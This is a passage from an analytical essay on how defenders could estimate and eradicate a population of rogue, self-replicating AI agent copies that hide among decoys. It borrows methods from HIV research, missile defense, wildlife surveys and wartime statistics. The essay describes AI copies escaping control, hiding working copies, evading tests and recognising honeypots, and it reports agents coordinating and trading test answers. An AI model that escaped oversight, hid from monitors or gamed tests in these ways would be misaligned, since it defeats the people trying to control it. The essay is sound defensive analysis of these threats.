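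Checking more stretches excludes more defective proviruses but also misses more intact ones. Scheck and colleagues measured this on proviruses with known sequences, using a test that checks up to four stretches. The test excluded 42% of defective proviruses with one stretch and 95% with four, but it detected a smaller share of the intact ones. For each patient, they use the strictest combination that works on that patient's virus, which may be fewer than four stretches. This produced a count for 94% of 99 samples, compared with 77% for the two-stretch assay.

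*Defective HIV-1 Proviruses Are Expressed and Can Be Recognized* (2017) showed that cells can make viral proteins from some defective proviruses, and that killer T cells, which destroy infected cells, recognize those proteins. *Role of Dendritic Cells in Exposing Latent HIV-1 for the Kill* describes these proviruses as decoy targets that divert killer T cells from the cells that could restart the infection. In laboratory experiments on patients' cells, adding killer T cells and drugs that wake the virus consistently reduced the total amount of HIV DNA but not the amount of virus able to replicate. A researcher who measured only total DNA would have thought the treatment was working. Diversion could explain the result, but cells with intact virus may also be harder to kill.

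### Warheads and balloons

In missile defense, defenders may be unable to tell a decoy from a warhead until it is almost too late. A balloon has far less mass than a nuclear warhead, but both follow the same path in space because there is no air to slow them. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains that metal-coated balloons can also match a warhead's appearance to radar, infrared sensors and cameras.

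A long-range missile launched from North Korea at the continental United States would spend about 20–30 minutes in space. When it came back into the atmosphere, the air would slow the balloon decoys much more than the dense warhead and separate them from it, but only in about the last 10 seconds before the warhead exploded. Defenders who waited that long could protect only a limited area, such as one city.

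An attacker can also disguise the warhead as a decoy by putting it inside a balloon, or vary the decoys so that defenders have no single pattern to look for. Even without decoys, defenders must tell warheads apart from ordinary debris. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a summary of a 2010 study by JASON, a scientific advisory panel, lists booster stages and fuel tanks among these objects.

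The main US missile defense system has 44 interceptors and would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead, so it could engage only 8–11 objects. It hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024, but those tests are weak evidence of how it would handle good decoys. Any decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the target, and testers programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference.

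The American Physical Society concludes that the problem of telling warheads from decoys "will remain unsolved" even if a new interceptor fixes some of the missile defense system's other problems. It expects the system to be unreliable against all but the simplest attacks over the 15 years it considered. The Pentagon's testing office is somewhat more favorable, finding that the system can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The difference depends largely on how good an attacker's decoys would be.

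Even a confirmed hit may not show what the interceptor destroyed. The US has placed sensors on commercial satellites to assess hits, but they weren't designed to distinguish warheads from decoys. They might distinguish a heavy warhead from a light balloon by the flash, but it is less clear that they could distinguish a warhead from part of a rocket.

Defenders may be able to expose decoys with tests that require something the decoys lack. For example, a cloud provider could require suspicious accounts to verify their payment method, which a decoy without money would fail to do. Investigators could also give an instance a task too difficult for a small model, which a decoy without a capable model would fail. These checks could alert the population that someone was looking for it, so defenders might prefer to run them shortly before a takedown.

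### What a low-resource decoy would lack

An imitation of a working copy might run a small model or none, use little computing power, control no money, be unable to reproduce, and have few contacts with other instances. Defenders could test for each of these, but nobody appears to have run any such test on decoy copies.

| Feature to test | Closest thing researchers have tried |
|---|---|
| Full weights, or access to a capable model | Identifying models from the text they write |
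| Sustained use of computing power | No known test on a rogue population |
| Control of funds | No known test on a rogue population |
| Ability to reproduce | Laboratory tests of self-replication |
| Ties to other instances | Tracing messages between OpenAI's agents after the July 2026 incident |

Two reports that are mainly about detecting AI agents operating where they shouldn't also discuss some evidence that could help to tell working copies from decoys. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts and rated 12 kinds of evidence that an AI system had escaped human control, but they had no confirmed incident on which to test their framework. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that almost nothing is known about how hacking agents behave or what traces they leave.

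Investigators who seized a server could check whether it held a complete set of model weights and try to run the model. Missing weights wouldn't prove that the copy was a decoy, because a working copy might use a model that runs elsewhere. If the weights were missing, investigators would look for credentials and network traffic that connected the server to such a model.

Before seizing an instance, investigators could study what it wrote. The method that Pasquini and colleagues used to identify models from their writing might expose a decoy running a much weaker model. A simpler method is to plant text that influences a language model but has no effect on an ordinary program. Pasquini and colleagues trace this idea to late 2024, when researchers built honeypots whose hidden instructions made attacking agents reveal themselves or sabotage their own work. A response would be good evidence that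 a model was present, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence that no model was there, because developers increasingly train models to ignore such instructions.

Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to companies that run AI models the most reliable place to detect an escaped agent, because most advanced models run at a small number of cloud providers. They rate this evidence as highly valuable and moderately feasible to collect. Monitoring this traffic would miss copies that run their own weights on rented or hijacked machines, although a hosting company could still measure how heavily those copies use its processors.

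They give a low rating to nonstop activity at inhuman speed because it is easy to mimic. A decoy could likewise keep a processor busy with pointless calculations. But the population would have to pay for that processor or hijack another, so a decoy that passed this test would lose much of its cost advantage.

A population that supports itself needs some copies that can earn and spend money. Bollinger and colleagues suggest using unusual bills and purchases of computing power as supporting evidence. A copy that pays for other copies' servers is probably a working copy. A copy without money could be a working copy or a decoy, because the population might let a few instances handle all its payments.

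**Reproduction.** Investigators could run a seized copy in an isolated laboratory to see whether it could set up another copy. Palisade's experiments measured this ability in models under much easier conditions than a real population would face. HIV researchers use a similar test, stimulating infected cells and waiting for live virus to appear. It undercounts intact proviruses because one round of stimulation doesn't activate all of them. A working AI copy might likewise fail to reproduce because it lacked a suitable target, or refuse because it recognized the test.

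Watching for replication outside the laboratory would avoid that problem but require much more data. Bollinger and colleagues consider replication across different companies' machines highly valuable evidence, but they think it would be hard to detect unless regulators could see private records.

**Ties to other instances.** A copy that assigns tasks to dozens of others is more likely to be a working copy than one that receives no messages. The OpenAI investigation showed that such relationships can be reconstructed, but the investigators had the agents' full transcripts and weren't trying to separate decoys from working copies. A careful working copy might communicate rarely, and a population could make its decoys exchange meaningless messages.

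No single organization is likely to have all this evidence. A hosting company might see processor use, a bank might see payments, and an AI provider might see what an agent asked its model to do. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attacking agents to spread their work across several models and companies, and propose an international exchange where companies could combine their observations. They also expect agents to vary their behavior so much that learned patterns would soon be out of date. Tests based on what a working copy needs should therefore stay useful longer than tests based on its past behavior.

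### What a 90% accurate test gets wrong

Suppose defenders have a test that correctly identifies 90% of working copies and 90% of decoys, and they apply it to 200 working copies and 800 decoys. The test flags 260 instances as working copies, but 80 of these are decoys, so only 69% of the flagged instances are working copies.

That is still much better than choosing at random, which would find a working copy 20% of the time. But the test becomes much less useful as the share of decoys rises.

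| Decoys among 1,000 instances | Working copies flagged | Decoys flagged | Flagged instances that are working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 800 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 950 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 990 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Defenders could target fewer decoys by adding a second test and acting only on instances that both tests flag. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, then with 800 decoys, both tests would flag 162 working copies and 8 decoys, so 95% of the flagged instances would be working copies. But defenders would miss 38 working copies instead of 20. The improvement would be smaller if one disguise could fool both tests, as a decoy with a capable model might fool both a writing test and a difficult task.

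Defenders could also use an imperfect test to correct a kill count. In the earlier example of 410 weekly kills, 400 were decoys and 10 were working copies. The test would flag 9 of the working copies and 40 of the decoys, for a total of 49. If *W* is the number of working copies among the dead, defenders expect

0.9*W* + 0.1(410 − *W*) = 49

which gives the correct answer, *W* = 10.

This correction works only if defenders know the test's error rates precisely. If the test actually flagged 12% of decoys instead of 10%, it would flag 57 instances, and the same calculation would give 20 working copies. If it flagged only 8%, the calculation would give none. An error of two percentage points could make defenders think they had killed twice as many working copies as they had, or none.

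HIV researchers can measure their tests' error rates because they can sequence a provirus and see whether it is complete. To do the same, defenders would need captured instances whose roles they already knew. They could build imitation decoys, but those might be easier to recognize than a population's real ones, as the balloons in the US missile tests probably were. A test that scored 90% on the imitations could therefore do much worse on real decoys.

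### When the decoy is a complete copy

Even a perfect examination of an instance's contents can't settle whether it is a working copy or a decoy if the decoy is a complete copy, because the two differ only in whether the population expects to lose them. An instruction or message might reveal that role, but it could also exist only in another copy's plans. Questioning the instance might not help either, because a decoy could sincerely believe that it was important.

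Defenders would have to judge an instance's role from evidence outside it. If other copies stopped working after a takedown, they had probably depended on the lost copy. If nothing changed, the lost copy might have been a decoy or a working copy with a spare ready to take over. A quick replacement would be equally ambiguous, since a population could replace either kind.

Defenders' ability to tell decoys from working copies would still limit how many decoys a population could maintain. If defenders could reject every imitation, the population in the earlier saturation example would have to replace its 80 imitations with 4 complete decoys. Defenders who couldn't tell those 4 from the 20 working copies would still hit a working copy 83% of the time.

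Defenders could therefore record how many of the instances they destroyed could have done a working copy's job. This count would include complete decoys, but these could have replaced lost working copies. It would also depend on abilities that investigators can test rather than the population's intentions.

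## Estimating how many working copies remain

Even if defenders could tell which of the copies they destroyed were decoys, they would still have to estimate how many working copies they had never found. The removal method described earlier estimates this from the decline in the number of copies destroyed over time, which decoys easily distort. Other methods use repeated sightings, test animals whose location the searchers already know, or serial numbers on captured equipment.

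### Sightings instead of kills

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from how often searchers come across the same members again. Suppose a biologist catches 20 turtles in a lake, paints a mark on each and releases them. A week later the biologist catches 30 turtles and finds paint on 5. One-sixth of the second catch has paint, so the 20 painted turtles are probably about one-sixth of the population, which makes 120 in all. In general, if *n* animals have marks and a second catch of *K* includes *k* of them, the estimate is

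*N* = *nK* / *k*

A destroyed copy can't be found a second time, so defenders using this method would have to record instances and leave them running, which would give those copies time to do harm or reproduce. They could shorten the delay by having two teams search separately during the same few days, compare their lists, and only then begin takedowns. Instances on both lists would take the place of the recaptured turtles. The teams would have to avoid sharing leads, because that would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. They would also need to tell when two sightings are of the same instance, which researchers who counted botnets by internet address couldn't do reliably.

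Decoys would still make the estimate too low. If each team finds 50% of the decoys and 5% of the working copies in the earlier population of 800 decoys and 200 working copies, each list has 410 instances. About 200 instances appear on both lists, nearly all of them decoys, and the formula gives a total of 838 instead of 1,000. Because the decoys are easier to find, the large overlap makes the search look more thorough than it was.

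### Different populations, same data

Statistical models can allow for some animals being harder to find than others. But *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models of this kind can predict nearly identical sightings from populations of very different sizes.

*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives a small example with five rounds of searching. The two models use different standard curves, the logit-normal and the beta, to describe how detection probability varies among animals. The table shows what a researcher would expect under each model after seeing 100 different animals.

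| Times seen in five rounds | Logit-normal model | Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| Twice | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Three times | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| Four times | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Five times | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Never | 83 | 156 |

A researcher would need an enormous sample to tell the two models apart using the first five rows. Yet one model implies a total of 183 animals, while the beta model, which puts more animals very close to a zero chance of being seen, implies 256.

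The problem remains even without nearly invisible animals. In another of Link's examples, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point in six rounds. Two models then predict exactly the same data, but one implies 15 unseen animals for every 100 seen and the other implies 22.

Other statisticians disputed how serious this was. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, recounts that one group worked out when a single family of models gives a unique answer, and that Link replied that different families could still give different answers. Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, argue that estimating the population size together with the variation in detection overcomes the problem. But no calculation can count animals that have no chance of being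 seen, and a rogue population would have a reason to make its working copies as hard to detect as possible. Defenders should therefore fit several plausible models and report the whole range of answers.

### A minimum estimate

A more modest approach is to estimate the smallest population that fits the sightings. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, review a formula that Anne Chao published in 1987 for this purpose. If searchers have seen *S* different instances, *f*₁ of them exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice, the population probably numbers at least

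*S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Suppose defenders have seen 120 instances over many searches, 40 of them once and 10 twice. The formula gives 120 + 1,600/20 = 200, so about 80 or more are still unseen. The 95% confidence interval for this minimum runs from about 154 to 309.

The formula ignores instances that turned up in search after search, because they reveal little about what the searches missed. Those seen only once or twice were nearly missed themselves. Chao and Colwell explain the reasoning using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers. If the 120 instances came from only five searches, a sixth should find about 40/5 = 8 new ones. The instances seen once have an average detection probability of about 12.5% per search. If unseen instances are equally hard to find, there must be 64 of them to produce 8 new sightings, and if they are harder to find, there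 must be more. (The answer is 64 instead of 80 because the exact formula multiplies the second term by (*T* − 1)/*T*, where *T* is the number of searches.)

The formula also assumes that searching leaves the population unchanged. Chao and Colwell describe a modified version for surveys that kill what they catch, but it requires surveyors to know what fraction of the area they have covered. Defenders would rarely know what fraction they had searched of all the places where a copy could run.

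If defenders searched the population of 800 decoys and 200 working copies five times without removing any, they would see about 820 instances, and the formula would give a minimum of 863. That minimum is correct but not very useful, because 775 of the instances seen would be decoys. If defenders could identify the 45 working copies they had seen, they could apply the formula to those alone. On average, they would have seen 40.7 of them once and 4.3 twice, and these counts give an estimate of almost exactly 200, the true number. The confidence interval would be wide, from about 100 to 490, because so few working copies were seen twice. Even so, separating working copies from decoys before applying the formula would improve the estimate more than any change to the formula itself.

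Even this minimum estimate leaves out copies that defenders almost never see. Suppose the population also had 1,000 dormant copies, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being seen in any one search. Five searches would most likely find none of them, so the numbers of copies seen once and seen twice would stay the same. The estimate would therefore not change, even though the population had doubled.

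### When searches find nothing

Near the end of a campaign, defenders may search repeatedly without finding anything. If each search independently has probability *p* of finding a particular copy, the chance that at least one of *n* searches finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Detection probability per search | Searches for a 95% chance of finding one copy | Chance that five searches miss it |
|---|---|---|
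| 50% | 5 | 3% |
| 20% | 14 | 33% |
| 5% | 59 | 77% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |

Defenders who had concluded from decoys that a search finds half of all instances would stop after five empty searches. If each search really had a 5% chance of finding a working copy, they would have needed 59. Five empty searches would still be good evidence against a larger group, since five searches would have a 92% chance of finding at least one of ten such copies. But a single copy that can reproduce might be enough to restart the population. The table also understates the number of searches needed if defenders keep scanning the same hosting companies with the same tool, because whatever hid a copy from the first scan would probably hide it from the rest.

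How much an empty search should reassure defenders also depends on how likely they already thought it was that no working copies remained. If they put that chance at 50%, five empty searches, each with a 5% chance of finding a single remaining copy, would raise it only to 56%. If they started at 90%, the same searches would raise it to 92%, and nearly all of that confidence would come from their original guess.

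Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison (2009), in *Quantifying eradication success*, faced the same problem with feral pigs on Santa Cruz Island, California. They used hunting records to estimate how detection improved with effort, then calculated how much searching managers needed to do before declaring the pigs gone. The answer depended heavily on managers' prior belief unless they searched more than 30 kilometers by air or 38 on foot for every square kilometer. But the hunting records come from pigs that hunters killed, and the last pigs may be warier. *Facing the dilemma at eradication's end*, which describes the same campaign, asks whether hunters had stopped finding pigs because none were left or because the survivors had become better at escaping detection.

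### Goats with radio collars

Wildlife managers can use tagged animals to measure directly what share of a population a survey detects. *A Semi-Automated Single Day Image Differencing Technique to Identify Animals* gives the example of an aerial survey in an area with 20 collared deer. If observers spot 10 of them, they are seeing about half of the deer, so a count of 40 implies a population of about 80.

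Eradication teams also find remaining animals by fitting a goat or pig with a radio collar and releasing it. Because these species are social, this "Judas" animal seeks out others. Hunters then follow the signal and shoot the animals it has joined.

*Quantifying the probability of detection of wild ungulates with the Judas technique* (Ramsey, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) estimates how well collared animals reveal survivors, based on how often the collared animals met one another. Within the area a collared animal used, its chance of detecting another animal averaged 9% a month for pigs on Santa Cruz Island and 11% for goats on Santiago Island in the Galápagos. At the pigs' rate, a single collared pig would need 32 months to have a 95% chance of revealing one wild pig in its area. After the searches stopped finding wild animals, the researchers put the probability of successful eradication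 at 87% for the pigs (range 44–100%) and 79% for the goats (range 22–99%).

Another Galápagos island, Pinta, shows what can happen without such checks. Hunters reported killing 41,390 goats there between 1971 and 1979, according to *Eradication of feral goats Capra hircus from Pinta Island, Galápagos, Ecuador* (Campbell, Donlan and colleagues, 2004). Nobody verified the figure, for example by collecting tails, and the hunters may have inflated it. Managers cut back hunting as goats became scarce and relied on hunters' word that none were left. They wrongly declared the island goat-free in 1985 and again in 1990, even though hunters had shot goats on the last trip before each announcement.

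In 1999, a new campaign killed 65 goats in two trips. Its managers also released 28 collared goats, which came from other islands so that catching them wouldn't make Pinta's own goats warier. Searchers found no more wild goats from August 1999 to June 2003. In October 2003, people searching the whole island for tortoises found one male goat, whose coloring showed that someone had almost certainly brought it there recently. Without that clue, managers might have thought they had missed a survivor.

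*Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) reports that teams on Isabela, the largest Galápagos island, used more than 700 collared goats and checked on them 5,470 times. About a quarter of the 4,524 wild goats shot during these operations were not with a collared goat, so the method didn't lead hunters to every goat. The teams left 266 collared goats on the island for later monitoring.

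Finding the last animals is also expensive. On Santiago, removing the final 1,000 of 79,579 goats took a third of the $6.1 million budget. A manager who judged hunters by kills per dollar would have cut their funding just before they succeeded. Reintroductions add to the cost. People brought goats back to Galápagos islands at least nine times after successful eradications. Most eradication programs fail, according to ConservationBytes' *World's largest successful island-wide eradication of invasive pigs* (2026), which reports that Australia's Kangaroo Island was officially declared free of feral pigs.

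Defenders could borrow the idea by placing test instances that resemble suspected working copies but can't spread, without telling the search teams where they are. If the teams found 2 of 40, their estimated detection probability would be about 5%, and 10 working copies found in the same search would imply a total of about 200. With only 40 test instances, though, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%, so defenders might need as few as 17 empty searches or nearly 500. The test would also overestimate the detection probability if the real copies were better hidden than the test instances.

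### Serial numbers on captured tanks

During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on tanks that their forces had captured or destroyed. If factories number tanks consecutively from 1, and the *k* captured tanks are a random sample with a highest number of *m*, the estimated total is

*N* = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

The added part is the average gap between the captured numbers, since the true maximum is probably about one gap above the highest number seen. If five tanks were captured and the highest number was 250, the estimate would be about 299.

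Conventional intelligence put German output at about 1,400 tanks a month between June 1940 and September 1942. Estimates from serial numbers put it at 246, and German records later showed 245. The serial-number estimates were less exact for single months. For June 1940, the serial-number estimate was 169 tanks and the intelligence estimate was 1,000, while the true figure was 122.

Unlike capture-recapture, this method works on destroyed equipment. If a rogue population numbered all its copies in one sequence, defenders could estimate how many it had made even if they captured only decoys. They would still have to work out how many of the total were working copies and how many of those remained.

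A population could defeat the method by giving its copies random identifiers. Defenders could also mistake some other number for a serial number. The agent that started the main message board in the OpenAI incident called itself PHASEONE10841. Wijk and colleagues explain that it took the name from its assigned task, so the number can't be used to estimate how many agents there were.

### Checking coverage in two AI investigations

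The same investigators also had to estimate how much of the incident their records covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched their roughly 1,300 transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a probable author for six more. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that because of gaps, the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it.

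An earlier set of about 285 transcripts did much worse on this kind of test. Wijk and colleagues could find the author of only 3 of 15 sampled messages about the attack, and a larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for known signs of the intrusion, whereas for the later set it searched for any agent that had used the board. Defenders who look only for signs they already know could likewise miss most of a population and wouldn't discover this without a second source to compare.

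This check measured coverage of only one board. The agents also communicated elsewhere, including on another board that started five hours earlier. Wijk and colleagues think these other channels carried a small minority of the messages. But most of their transcripts came from agents that had used the main board, so agents that communicated only elsewhere would have been much harder to notice.

Volunteers who searched for AI agents in September 2026 had no complete record of agent activity to check their results against. Researchers had reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, were using an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Within hours, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing other sites missing from the report. He had told his own AI agent to search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the known agents used. Axios' *Researchers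 playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that his group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry class's wiki. Most finds were only a handful of posts, much of the activity lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company.

The number of known sites rose because more people were looking, so the rise is little evidence that agents were spreading to new ones. The volunteers could learn more by recording who found each site independently. If several people kept finding the same 14, few similar sites would probably be left, but if each person found different ones, there would probably be many more. Either way, a search based on the habits of known agents could miss agents with different habits.

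### A ledger for a takedown campaign

A campaign could publish these measurements each week instead of a single kill count. The entries below are invented and describe a week with 410 removals.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Removals by kind | 8 able to do a working copy's job, 352 imitations, 50 undetermined |
| Confidence in removals | 330 confirmed by examining the machine, 80 inferred from a closed account |
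| Replacement | At least 380 instances started since the last report |
| Search effort | 3,000 staff hours at 60 hosting companies; teams found 2 of 40 test instances |
| Working copies left | Minimum estimate of 200, with a range of 100–490 |
| Computing use | Unexplained use of rented processors down 1% |
| Harm | 31 intrusions traced to the population, up from 29 |

The first two rows would separate closed accounts from working copies that investigators had examined, so that a closed account would count for less, much as the Allied grades separated known U-boat sinkings from probable ones. To measure replacement, defenders should use the date an instance started, if hosting records show it, because a newly found instance may have been running for months. The search effort row would let readers judge whether removals fell because there were fewer copies or because defenders searched less.

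The last two rows don't depend on finding individual instances. Suppose each of the 800 decoys uses a twentieth of the computing power of a working copy. Together the decoys use the same computing power as 40 working copies, so the whole population, including the 200 actual working copies, uses the equivalent of 240. Destroying every decoy would cut the number of instances by 80% but computing use by only 17%, whereas destroying half of the working copies would cut computing use by 42%. Measuring computing use would lose this advantage over counting instances if the decoys were complete copies that ran constantly. Computing use could also fall because working copies had gone dormant, and defenders would have to separate the population's use from that of legitimate customers.

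Harm is the measure that matters most to the public, but it can lag behind changes in the population's size. Victims may take months to discover an intrusion, and a population saving its resources for later might do little harm in the meantime. A fall in harm would be more convincing evidence that the population is shrinking if computing use and the estimated number of working copies fell too, and if the search teams were still finding the test instances.

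The rogue AI population could also read a published ledger, and exact search locations and test results would reveal where defenders were least likely to look. A campaign might therefore publish those entries as ranges and give the details only to independent reviewers.
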